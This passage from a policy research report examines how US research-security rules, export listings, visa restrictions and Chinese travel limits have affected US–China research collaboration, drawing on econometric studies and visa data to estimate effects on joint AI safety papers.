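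Cao and colleagues use a stronger method, but they study patents rather than papers. They compared 182 listed Chinese firms with similar firms that were not listed, using a difference-in-differences design on patents from 2006 to 2021. The two groups had followed similar trends before the listings. Afterwards, the listed firms worked less with American inventors and filed fewer and lower-quality patents. The whole decline in the number of patents came from firms that had previously worked with Americans.

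The listings also harmed unlisted firms. In the technical fields where the listed firms mainly worked, Chinese firms with past American collaborators filed significantly fewer patents, as did American firms with past Chinese collaborators. This suggests that a listing can discourage cooperation with organisations it does not name.

These results are hard to apply to joint papers. Cao and colleagues left out universities and research institutes, which write many of the papers. Companies also usually keep an invention private until they apply for a patent, so the exemption for fundamental research does not cover the work behind it. A listing could therefore cut joint patents sharply but have little direct effect on joint papers.

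Some researchers appear to avoid cooperation that the law allows. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that researchers worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. He said he had seen very few US–China collaborations, if any, though WIRED's count of joint papers at NeurIPS suggests they are more common than that. Another American professor, who publishes all his research, said he was careful about contact with Chinese colleagues because it might attract scrutiny. Neither specifically blamed the Entity List.

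Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million Web of Science publications from the past 25 years and found that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. BIS added Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii to the Entity List that year. The China Initiative was already under way, so a national total cannot separate its effects from those of the listings. Stanford HAI's broader count of joint AI papers was still rising in 2021.

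## What have research-security rules done to joint research?

American research-security rules have probably reduced joint work with China, partly by making scientists more cautious than the rules require. Few of the rules forbid joint papers, but scientists who want federal money must report their foreign ties, and those who leave something out can lose grants or jobs. Since 2018, American scientists with Chinese co-authors have lost funding and citations compared with similar colleagues, and Chinese scientists who relied on American co-authors have published less in leading journals. No study has measured the effect on AI research alone. AI safety researchers with private funding are probably less exposed than the scientists in these studies.

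### How the rules reach a researcher

Most American research-security rules apply when a scientist seeks a federal grant. The applicant has to list foreign appointments, grants and other support, including any unrelated to the proposed project. A professor with a paid summer post in Wuhan must report it. Writing a paper with a colleague in Wuhan usually matters less. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, requires advance approval when a foreign partner does a significant part of a project it funds.

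In August 2018, NIH director Francis Collins asked universities to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

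Three months after Collins's letter, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative. Its stated aim was to stop economic espionage, but Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) note in *Scientific Isolation?* that only a small share of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many cases involved researchers who had not told a federal funder about Chinese posts or income. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases, a figure Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) use in *Building a Wall Around Science*. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the Science journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that there was very little evidence that anyone had passed trade secrets to China. The department closed the programme in February 2022, though agencies went on investigating grant holders. ASPI reports that Congress has been pushing to revive the programme.

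Federal agencies have since checked proposals more closely before funding them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 excludes scientists from federal awards if they take part in "malign" foreign talent programmes, a category Congress wrote with China's recruitment schemes in mind. The Defense Department has reviewed research proposals for risky foreign ties since 2023, and the National Science Foundation announced a similar process in 2024. If reviewers find a problem, they can ask the university to reduce the risk, for example by having the scientist give up a foreign post.

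The SAFE Research Act, which the House of Representatives included in its version of the 2026 defence bill, would have gone much further. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated with people at institutions that the bill classed as hostile. Co-authoring a paper would have counted as collaboration, so a professor who wrote one jailbreak paper with researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology could have lost access to federal grants for unrelated work. Congress left the act out of the final law in December 2025, but its supporters can propose it again in later defence bills.

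### The science agreement and rules in other countries

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 that sets terms for cooperation between their government agencies. It lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it that December but limited it to basic research, excluding critical and emerging technologies such as AI. According to ASPI, the Biden administration also removed provisions that had encouraged ties between institutions outside government channels.

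The narrowing of the US–China Science and Technology Agreement has probably had little direct effect on joint safety papers, because professors never needed the agreement to write a paper together. The change matters more for work between government agencies. If American and Chinese government laboratories wanted to test AI models together, they would probably have to arrange it separately.

Canada has gone further than the United States in naming institutions. In January 2024 it published a list of about 100 foreign research organisations, most of them Chinese, that it considers a risk to national security. Its federal granting councils will not fund a project in a sensitive field such as AI if anyone working on it is currently affiliated with a listed organisation or receives money from one. The rule covers only these grants, so a Canadian scientist with other funding can still write a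 paper with someone at a listed university.

Elsewhere, the clearest change has been in funding. Australian Research Council funding for projects with China-based partners fell from a peak of A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024, according to ASPI. British public funding for joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. These totals do not show whether funders rejected more proposals or researchers submitted fewer. New Zealand renewed its science agreement with China in 2023 but dropped nanotechnology and superconductors from the priority areas, leaving health, food and environmental science.

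The British case suggests that most joint papers do not depend on dedicated grants. Funding from those grants fell by more than 99%, but the intensity of British collaboration with China only levelled off, and not until 2021. Researchers presumably kept writing papers together, supported by their salaries and general grants.

China has changed its own policies too. Flynn and colleagues note that in March 2020 its government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. According to the Quincy Institute, the five-year plan for 2016–20 included a dedicated programme for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since have had no separate section on it. The institute does not take this to mean that Beijing has lost interest. Chinese law also restricts sending some data abroad, which can keep a partner from sharing a dataset.

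The number of joint papers could have fallen after 2018 because of American rules, Chinese policy or the pandemic. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the American rules by comparing scientists exposed to them with similar scientists who were less exposed.

### American scientists with Chinese co-authors

Jia and colleagues studied life scientists in the United States, the group that depends most on the NIH. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change in a similar unexposed group. The exposed group was 35,140 senior scientists who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had written with colleagues in other foreign countries during those years but had no co-authors in China until at least 2018. They followed both groups from 2015 to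 2021, treating 2019 as the first year in which the investigations could have affected publications.

The table shows the average number of citations to the papers that a scientist published in a year.

| Scientists' earlier foreign co-authors | Papers from 2015–2018 | Papers from 2019–2021 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some in China | 383.8 | 147.4 | −61.6% |
| Only in other countries | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58.0% |

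Citations fell steeply in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them, and the method is meant to subtract that common fall. If citations to the scientists with Chinese co-authors had fallen by 58.0%, as in the other group, they would have averaged about 161 a year. They actually averaged 147, about 9% less. The comparison has to use percentages because the scientists with Chinese co-authors started with more than three times as many citations, so the same percentage fall would have been a larger absolute loss for them.

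The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path without the investigations. Nobody can observe that directly, but Jia and colleagues found no sign that the groups were already moving apart before 2019. After adjusting for each scientist's earlier productivity, NIH funding and predicted Asian heritage, they estimated that citations fell by 10.5% and the number of biomedical papers by about 2%.

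The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, which is the obvious alternative explanation because it made work with China especially difficult. The gap was also larger in fields that relied more on the NIH or had more joint work with China. In fields where the share of US–China papers was 4 percentage points higher, the estimated loss of citations was 6 points larger. A general disruption to science would not obviously produce that pattern, though a disruption specific to China could explain part of it.

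Citations may have fallen because the papers became weaker or because other scientists became less willing to cite them, and Jia and colleagues cannot tell which. They also found that papers with Chinese co-authors declined in the exposed group relative to the other group, with no offsetting rise in work with other countries. That comparison is lopsided because the other group, by definition, had no Chinese co-authors before 2019, so its number of such papers could only stay at zero or rise. The fall in overall citations is less affected by this problem.

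Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied research funding across science and engineering. They compared 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2018 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. Their total funding fell by 10.8%, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data do not show whether the scientists applied less often or reviewers treated their applications less favourably.

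Scientists with Chinese co-authors also became more likely to change subject. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those cited in earlier ones. Gang Chen, for example, an MIT engineer whom federal prosecutors charged in 2021 and cleared a year later, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Among scientists who changed subject the most, those with Chinese co-authors lost no more federal funding than the others. Changing subject may not be what protected them, because scientists with strong reputations may find it easier both to move and to win grants. Changing subject did not help junior scientists, those of Asian descent, or those in the fields that lost the most people.

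Some scientists left research altogether. By the end of 2021, 92% of those with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The departures were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56% of those with Chinese co-authors, but 64% of those in that group who stopped publishing.

### Chinese scientists who relied on American co-authors

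Aghion and colleagues used a database of 78 million publications to identify 23,662 researchers in China who had worked heavily with Americans but not with Europeans between 2008 and 2012. They compared this group with 17,858 researchers who had worked heavily with Europeans but not with Americans. Chinese policies on publishing applied to both groups, so a gap between them is more likely to come from American measures. The study treats all the restrictions of 2018 as one event because the NIH investigations and the China Initiative began so close together.

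Chinese researchers' work with Americans fell after 2018. The number of papers, weighted by the share of American co-authors on each, dropped by about 7% relative to the comparison group's work with Europeans, and by about 14% in the most cited 5% of journals. Chinese researchers kept more of their long-standing American partners but took on fewer new ones. This matches interviews by Jia and colleagues, in which several American scientists were reluctant to start projects with people in China.

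The Chinese researchers were as likely as before to gain a new co-author of any nationality, but the replacements had weaker publication records. The total number of papers fell by about 1%, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Citations fell by 6%, and papers in top journals by about 9%.

These losses were larger than the Americans' share of the work would suggest. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss in top-journal papers was about four times that share. For a team of four with one American, that is roughly like losing the whole paper instead of a quarter of it. The most cited researchers lost the most, as did those in fields where American authors were dominant, such as materials science and pharmacology.

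Some of these results depend on the method. Without adjustments for field, seniority and earlier productivity, the two groups often had different trends even before 2018. The sample also excludes researchers who had worked with both Americans and Europeans, who on average had stronger records. Aghion and colleagues mention that Li and Wang (2024), using a similar design, found a considerably smaller effect.

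Aghion and colleagues estimate that China had lost about 20% of its top-journal papers and 4% of all its papers by 2021. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it scales up results from a selected group of researchers. China's output in top journals kept rising despite the estimated loss.

Flynn and colleagues found little or no fall in the output of Chinese scientists who had relied on American research. They identified reliance by whether a scientist mostly cited American or British papers, while Aghion and colleagues looked at co-authors, and a Chinese scientist can keep reading American papers after an American partner withdraws. Flynn's data also end in 2019, which avoids the pandemic but leaves only a year or so to detect any effect of the 2018 measures. Chinese teams did, however, begin citing American research less, particularly recent and influential papers, while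 American teams cited Chinese research about as often as before.

### Rules or fear?

Flynn and colleagues argue that perceived hostility changed scientists' behaviour more than formal policy did. They date the start of the change to 2016, when anti-Chinese rhetoric rose during the presidential campaign, rather than 2018. Using names to infer ethnicity, they found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive than similar colleagues and 10% more likely to stop publishing. The changes also affected people the China Initiative was unlikely to target, including ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries and some with no professional ties to China. Applications and enrolments by Chinese graduate students also fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states.

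The other studies give more mixed evidence on whether fear of investigation or the formal rules caused the losses. Jia and colleagues found that scientists at universities with publicly reported investigations fared no worse than those elsewhere. The effect therefore spread well beyond the people under investigation, which supports fear as the explanation. But the losses were larger in fields that relied more on the NIH, and Li and colleagues found the biggest funding gap in federal money, where formal rules apply. The two explanations also overlap, because a scientist may fear an investigation only because the agencies have rules to enforce.

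Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them all but closed a laboratory. Others had faced no investigation but said that continuing to work with China meant frequently consulting university administrators about changing rules, and that a reporting mistake could attract intense scrutiny. Some felt they had to choose between federal money and their Chinese partners. The few who reported little effect were not of Chinese heritage. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, but they help explain why researchers would give up work that the law allows.

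Larger surveys have found the same worries. ABC17 News reports that in a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. According to R&D World, 65% of the researchers in a 2023 study were worried about collaborating with China, and 86% thought it had become harder to recruit international students than five years earlier. These results may overstate how common such worries are if worried scientists were more likely to respond. The surveys also measure feelings and intentions, which need not lead people to stop collaborating.

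Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Lee and Li of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of the scientists who had done research involving China in the previous three years, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, which 61% gave, was that they wanted to keep their distance from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. That would be about 10% of all the scientists who had worked with China, far more than ever faced charges.

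*Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politics of health research, reports that Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, said some government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers. She promised guidelines to repair the relationship. If fear has been the main cause of the harm to joint research, such promises may take years to have much effect, and closing the China Initiative in 2022 may have helped less than its critics hoped.

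### What carries over to AI safety?

The only claim specific to AI rests on a figure that later changed. In 2022 Michael Sellitto, deputy director of Stanford HAI, told Tech Monitor that the China Initiative and political tension had helped cause a 6% fall in joint US–China AI papers in 2021. The next edition of Stanford HAI's data showed a small rise for that year instead, so the initiative may have slowed the growth of joint AI papers but probably did not reduce their number.

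The studies that use comparison groups cover computing at most as one field among many.

| Study | People studied | Last year of data | Main estimate | Computing included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues | life scientists in the US with Chinese co-authors | 2021 | citations down about 10% | no |
| Li and colleagues | scientists and engineers in the US with Chinese co-authors | 2023 | federal funding down 17.5% | yes |
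| Aghion and colleagues | researchers in China with American co-authors | 2021 | citations down 6% | yes, one of 16 fields |
| Flynn and colleagues | ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | 2019 | output down 8–11% | yes, one of 11 fields |

None of the four studies gives an estimate for AI, and the effects varied enough between fields that an average could be misleading. Much of the AI safety research on large language models appeared after 2021, and only the funding study covers any time after that year.

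The effect on safety research may be smaller. Many safety researchers work for AI companies or are funded by private foundations, so they don't file federal grant applications that would require them to disclose a Chinese partner. They don't face the choice between federal money and Chinese colleagues that some of the life scientists described. Joint safety experiments on public models also need little shared equipment, while several of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed relied on laboratories and machines in China.

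Private funding gives researchers only limited protection from these rules, however. Federal disclosure rules cover a researcher's other work as well as the federally funded project, so a professor with a foundation grant for alignment and a federal grant for robotics has to report foreign support for either. Some private money also passes through a federal agency. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Open Philanthropy, a private funder, set up a joint programme on safe machine learning, whose applicants had to follow the NSF's rules. Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes more safety research than any other institution in ETO's data, also receives a large amount of federal money.

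Nobody knows how many joint safety papers have federal support, and the available funding data are a poor guide. Li and colleagues found a smaller loss in total funding than in federal funding, which would fit the idea that other sources replaced some of the lost federal money. But they warn that their database identifies grants from companies and universities poorly. The database misses much of the money that pays for safety research.

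Two other findings suggest that AI safety may be more exposed than the average field. Departures from research were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing, which are near the centre of US–China competition. Chinese researchers also lost more in fields where Americans dominate, because good partners elsewhere were harder to find. The United States publishes more safety research than any other country, so a Chinese safety researcher who loses an American partner may have trouble finding an equally prominent one.

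Fear also affects people regardless of who funds them. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016, and that many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The researchers estimate that, because of this decline, about 5,760 Chinese students in science and engineering did not start doctorates in the United States between 2016 and 2019. Most would have graduated in the early 2020s. Chinese scientists who trained in the United States and then went home have been among the most frequent co-authors of American AI researchers, so these students might have written some of the joint safety papers that are missing today.

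## What have visa and travel limits done to joint research?

Visa and travel limits have probably reduced joint research less so far than they will later. People who study or work in the other country tend to keep writing with the colleagues they met there, so when a government keeps a student out, many of the lost papers are ones the student would have written after graduating. Since 2020 the United States has refused or revoked the visas of several thousand Chinese graduate students and researchers whom it links to China's military strategy. China has begun to restrict foreign travel by its leading AI staff. Nobody seems to have published a study of either policy's effect on joint AI papers.

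### Why movement matters

The main evidence that people who move keep working with their old colleagues is AlShebli et al.'s migration data on 362,929 AI scientists. In these data, China and the United States were each other's largest source of incoming scientists.

Scientists who moved from the United States to China were on average more experienced, more productive and more cited than those who moved from China to the United States. But the 100 leading institutions in AI hired 37% of the scientists who arrived in the United States from China, and only 20% of those who went the other way. Judging by their names, 98.8% of the scientists moving to the United States had Asian ancestry, as did 96.0% of those moving to China. Limits on Chinese students, or fear of investigation among scientists of Chinese descent, could therefore affect nearly all the people in this exchange.

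The data track moves through published papers, so they don't count a student who left China before publishing, took a doctorate at Stanford and stayed. This leaves out many of the people for whom student visas matter most. The figures also end in 2021, so they can't show whether scientists who have moved since then keep working with their old colleagues as often as earlier movers did.

### Whom Proclamation 10043 bars

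President Trump signed *Proclamation 10043* (Federal Register, 2020) on 29 May 2020, and it took effect three days later. It suspends entry for certain Chinese nationals who want to do research or study above undergraduate level on an F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visa. It covers anyone who receives funding from, or has ever worked, studied or done research at, an organisation in China that "implements or supports" the country's "military-civil fusion strategy". The proclamation defines that strategy as acquiring foreign technology, especially critical and emerging technology, and diverting it to China's armed forces.

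The proclamation names no universities and leaves the Secretary of State to identify the people it covers. Boston University's 2021 notice *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* pointed out that the State Department had not published its criteria. Applicants have had to infer them from refusals. The World's *Chinese students hit US visa rejections amid tension* (2021) lists Beihang, Northwestern Polytechnical and Harbin Engineering University among the universities whose graduates reported refusals. All three are on the Entity List. Graduates of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications reported refusals too.

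Here is how the rule would apply to some invented applicants.

| Applicant | Barred? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harbin Institute of Technology graduate starting an AI doctorate | probably | past study at a covered university is enough |
| Harbin school-leaver starting a bachelor's degree | no | the rule exempts undergraduate study |
| Harbin Institute of Technology graduate with a US green card | no | the rule exempts permanent residents |
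| Harbin Institute of Technology graduate with a job offer and a work visa | no | the rule covers only F and J visas |
| Harbin Institute of Technology graduate starting a doctorate in medieval history | possibly not | officials can exempt fields of no use to the strategy |
| Tsinghua graduate starting an AI doctorate | unclear | depends on unpublished criteria |

The proclamation claims that Chinese authorities use some graduate students to collect intellectual property. Consulates can easily apply a test based on an applicant's institutions, but it ignores what the applicant did there. One group of prosecutions also did little to support the government's broader case. In 2020 prosecutors charged five Chinese scientists at universities in California and Indiana with lying on their visa applications about possible military ties. According to The World, the Justice Department dropped the charges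 in July 2021, citing an FBI report that such offences often had no connection to technology theft.

### Refusals and revocations

Soon after the proclamation, newspapers reported official estimates that it could affect 3,000 to 5,000 students. CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* checked this estimate using data on Chinese students' undergraduate universities. It concluded that the number would probably be in the low to mid-thousands each year, depending on how the government applied the rule. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first four months.

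The later figures are at or below the low end of that range. The table lists temporary visa refusals by US fiscal year (October to September).

| Fiscal year | Refusals | What the figure covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 1,964 | Proclamation 10043 | VOA |
| 2022 | 1,764 | all proclamations suspending entry | State Department |
| 2023 | 1,209 | all proclamations suspending entry | State Department |
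| 2024 | 1,102 | all proclamations suspending entry | State Department |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*, a yearly table that combines refusals under different proclamations. The number of refusals under Proclamation 10043 alone was therefore probably lower than these figures. Few applicants got a refusal overturned, with 48 successes recorded in 2024. Refusals have fallen since 2022, possibly because graduates of the affected universities stopped applying rather than because consulates became more lenient.

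According to VOA, the refusals in 2021 equaled about 2% of the visas the United States issued to Chinese students that year. This figure understates the rule's effect on future researchers because the total includes undergraduates, whom the proclamation doesn't cover. The refusals also fall on graduates of relatively few universities. Some of these universities, such as Beihang, do research on robustness, so some of the refused applicants may have wanted to work on safety.

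### The announcement of May 2025 and the rules since

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the United States would begin revoking the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of future applicants from China and Hong Kong (TRT World, *Rubio says US will begin revoking visas for Chinese students*). The United States then had about 277,000 Chinese students. The announcement did not define the critical fields, but AI would presumably be one of them. Two weeks later, Trump said Chinese students would remain welcome under a trade deal with Beijing.

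The State Department does not seem to have published a count of revocations under this announcement. In the year after Trump returned to office, it revoked about 8,000 student visas from all countries, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The state of international enrollment in 6 charts*. Even if all of them had belonged to Chinese students, that would be about 3% of the Chinese students in the country. Revocations of all kinds of visa have since accelerated, passing 300,000 by November 2026. *US revoked 300,000 visas under Trump* (Vats, 2026) reports that the department gave a breakdown by country only for one small category, visas revoked for "birth tourism". The department attributed most of the total to crime, fraud, immigration violations and similar grounds. The public figures therefore show no sign of mass revocations aimed at Chinese AI students, but they are too coarse to rule out a smaller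 campaign.

Another rule would have affected doctoral students from every country. Foreign students can normally stay for as long as their course lasts. Truthout's *Trump Administration Is Reviving a Visa Rule That Could Disrupt Higher Education* explains that from 15 September 2026 the government planned to admit them for a fixed period, generally four years, and require them to apply to the immigration service to stay longer. Many American doctorates take longer than that. A federal judge put the rule on hold and then struck it down on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge tosses new visa rules for foreign students, journalists*. He said it would prevent the long periods of study that a doctorate requires. The government had already appealed against the temporary hold.

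As of late 2026, Chinese doctoral students who get a visa can still stay for the length of their course. Proclamation 10043 lasts until a president ends it.

The United Kingdom examines applications individually through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Many foreign nationals need an ATAS certificate before they can get a visa for postgraduate study or research in sensitive science and engineering subjects. The government extended the scheme from students to researchers in 2021. It covers Chinese nationals but exempts Americans. Refusals mostly affect joint papers by British and Chinese researchers, but they also make it harder for students rejected by the United States to train in another English-speaking country.

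### Chinese limits on travel

The American rules mainly affect people at the start of their careers, while the reported Chinese limits apply to established researchers and executives. Most of what is known about the Chinese limits comes from unnamed sources. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Reuters's summary, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information and that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. Executives who did travel had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell the authorities whom they had met. China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to Reuters.

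GZERO Media (2025) described these instructions as warnings from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai, not an official ban. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed government approval before any trip abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer, according to the Straits Times' version of the report, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. By September, the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of key staff, even for short trips, according to Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission to travel*,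 which also relies on Bloomberg.

Beijing has publicly announced broader exit rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Chinese citizens who break the rules on importing and exporting technology may now be barred from leaving the country. Those who do something illegal abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. The State Council says the rules protect national sovereignty, security and development interests (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that the offences were vague enough to give the authorities wide discretion. If Beijing adopts its proposed export controls on AI, a researcher who sends an American colleague a controlled tool without a licence could face an exit ban as well as a penalty for the export.

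Travel limits shouldn't affect existing partnerships much, because co-authors can exchange drafts and code online. New partnerships are more vulnerable, since they often begin when people meet at a conference or spend a few months in the same lab. The approval requirement affects company researchers most, but Bloomberg notes that China has restricted travel by some prominent university researchers for years. Bloomberg also suggests that the new limits may lead engineers with international ambitions to leave China earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission.

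### What enrolment figures can show

The number of Chinese students in the United States was falling before the 2025 measures. It dropped 4.1% between the 2022–23 and 2023–24 academic years, according to Higher Ed Dive, and India overtook China as the largest source of foreign students. China's college-age population is shrinking, so visa policy is only one possible cause.

Between May and August 2025, the State Department issued 46% fewer F-1 visas, the main type of student visa, to Chinese applicants than in the same months of 2017. The Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) attributes the figure to the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration. But visas for Indian students fell by 60%, and neither Proclamation 10043 nor Rubio's announcement covers Indians. Something that affected both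 countries, such as the State Department's halt to new visa appointments in late May 2025, probably explains much of the drop. The comparison with 2017 also reflects the pandemic and eight years of demographic change.

New foreign enrolment from all countries also fell, by 7.2% in 2024–25, and a survey of more than 800 colleges found a further 17% fall in autumn 2025, according to Higher Ed Dive. These figures include undergraduates, who write few research papers. None of these counts shows how many Chinese students start doctorates in computer science, the number that matters most for joint AI research.

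A computer scientist at a leading public university in the United States told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, which he attributed to the chilling effect of American policy. This is one person's impression, and good jobs at Chinese AI companies could produce the same result. If he is right about the cause, the policy affects many more people than those who are refused visas.

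Deterrence can matter as much as refusals. Flynn and colleagues estimated the number of Chinese students who did not start American doctorates between 2016 and 2019, before the proclamation existed. Their figure is roughly three times the number of refusals in fiscal year 2021.

### How one refusal removes papers years later

Suppose a student finishes a master's degree at the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2021 and wins a doctoral place at Berkeley to study adversarial attacks on image classifiers, but the US consulate refuses his visa because of his university. This has happened to real applicants. *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, an article in the state-run China Daily, describes a refusal sheet with a handwritten note giving "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology" as the reason.

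If Lin had got the visa, he might have graduated in 2026 and returned to a post at a Chinese university. At the rates AlShebli and colleagues found, 57% of his papers there would have had American co-authors at first and about 36% ten years later, compared with about 3% if he had never left China.

| Years | If Lin gets the visa | If the consulate refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–2026 | doctorate at Berkeley, papers count as American | doctorate in Harbin, papers count as Chinese |
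| 2027 | 2.3 of his 4 papers are joint | 0.1 of 4 |
| 2036 | 1.4 of 4 | 0.1 of 4 |
| Total for 2027–2036 | 18.6 joint papers | 1.2 |

If the rate falls steadily over the decade, the visa refusal results in about 17 fewer joint papers, with all of the losses coming at least six years after the consulate's decision. During the years Lin would have spent at Berkeley, the number of joint papers is the same with or without the refusal.

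A visa refusal could reduce joint papers sooner. Scientists who move to the United States often keep working with earlier collaborators. If Lin had already published with a group in Harbin and kept working with it from Berkeley, joint papers could have started to appear within a year or two of his arrival, and a refusal would have prevented those too.

The net loss is probably less than seventeen. Lin's would-be supervisor might give the place to another Chinese student who later goes home. Lin might also meet Americans through a doctorate in Toronto or Singapore. And people who choose to move may already have been more interested in working abroad, and matching them on experience, output and citations doesn't correct for that.

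The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the effect on the national total. The earlier table shows 6,039 refusals over four years. If a tenth of those people would have become AI researchers in the United States, and half of those would have returned to China, about 300 people would each be writing about 1.7 fewer joint papers a year. That is about 500 papers a year, or 5% of the roughly 10,000 joint AI papers that American and Chinese researchers wrote in 2021. The fractions are guesses, and some of the refusals were made under other proclamations. A loss of that size would be hard to distinguish from revisions to the databases' figures.

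### Why data to 2024 come too early

Most of the effect of even the 2020 proclamation is too recent to appear in the data. The first students it kept out would have started doctorates in autumn 2020 and graduated in about 2025 or 2026, so the joint papers they would have written after returning to China would only now be appearing. The pandemic also hides any immediate effect. American consulates in China stopped processing student visas for 16 months, until May 2021, according to Boston University, and students from both Tsinghua and Harbin had trouble getting to the United States in 2020.

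| Measure | What it interrupts | When joint papers might start to go missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proclamation 10043 (2020) | doctorates that would have ended in 2025 or 2026 | a few from 2021, most from about 2026 |
| Visa revocations (2025) | doctorates already under way | from about 2026 |
| Fewer new student visas (2025) | doctorates that would have ended in about 2030 | mostly from about 2031 |
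| Chinese travel approval (2026) | visits and meetings that lead to new projects | from about 2027 |

Visa revocations could raise the number of joint papers for a while. When a Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley writes a paper with her supervisor, it counts as American. If she loses her visa and finishes the same project at a university in Wuhan, the paper lists institutions in both countries and counts as joint. Someone looking only at the totals could mistake this increase for growing cooperation.

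Counts that end in 2024 predate three of the four measures in the table. WIRED's NeurIPS figures extend to 2025, but authors submitted that year's papers in mid-May, about two weeks before Rubio's announcement.

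## Has safety held up better or worse than AI research overall?

Nobody seems to have compared US–China co-authorship in AI safety with co-authorship in AI research overall, and the available figures don't settle which held up better. To keep pace with American and Chinese output between 2019 and 2024, joint safety papers had to reach about 2.8 times their 2019 number, while joint AI papers as a whole had to reach only about 1.7 times theirs. Joint AI papers had probably fallen behind by 2021. Joint safety papers probably fell behind too, because they had to grow so fast to keep up.

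### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison needs the same database, years and method of assigning papers to countries for both fields. ETO's *Documentation* for its cross-border data describes yearly counts of joint papers in eight fields: AI as a whole, AI safety, computer vision, language processing, large language models, robotics, cybersecurity, and chip design. ETO uses the same corpus and methods for all eight, and for a companion dataset of national totals.

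Three steps turn these counts into a comparison. Divide each year's joint papers by the 2019 number, do the same for each country's total output, then divide the joint index by the geometric mean of the two national ones:

relative intensity = joint index ÷ √(American index × Chinese index)

A result of 1 means intensity has not changed since 2019, and 0.8 means it has fallen by 20%. ETO's downloadable files hold the joint counts, but its articles seem to report the US–China trend only for AI as a whole.

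Comparing joint safety papers from one source with joint AI papers from another would not work, because differences in counting alone could produce a large gap. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which uses ETO's data, puts joint AI papers at more than 46,000 over a decade. Stanford HAI's 2023 figures imply over 20,000 in 2020 and 2021 alone, although both datasets came from the same Georgetown centre. The two counts almost certainly used different definitions or versions of the data.

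The fields also overlap, so a joint paper on jailbreaking a chatbot can count toward AI safety, large language models and AI as a whole. This barely affects the main comparison, because safety made up only about 4.5% of American AI papers and 1.5% of Chinese ones in ETO's totals for 2019 to 2024.

### How fast joint papers had to grow

At the growth rates that ETO reports for safety papers, 66% in the United States and 365% in China, keeping intensity constant from 2019 to 2024 required joint papers to multiply by

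√(1.66 × 4.65) = √7.72 ≈ 2.78

ETO reports growth of 35% in the United States and 119% in China for AI as a whole, so the benchmark is √(1.35 × 2.19) ≈ 1.72. The table applies the same formula to other fields, including three that ETO's cross-border files do not cover separately: autonomy, adversarial machine learning, and AI for cybersecurity.

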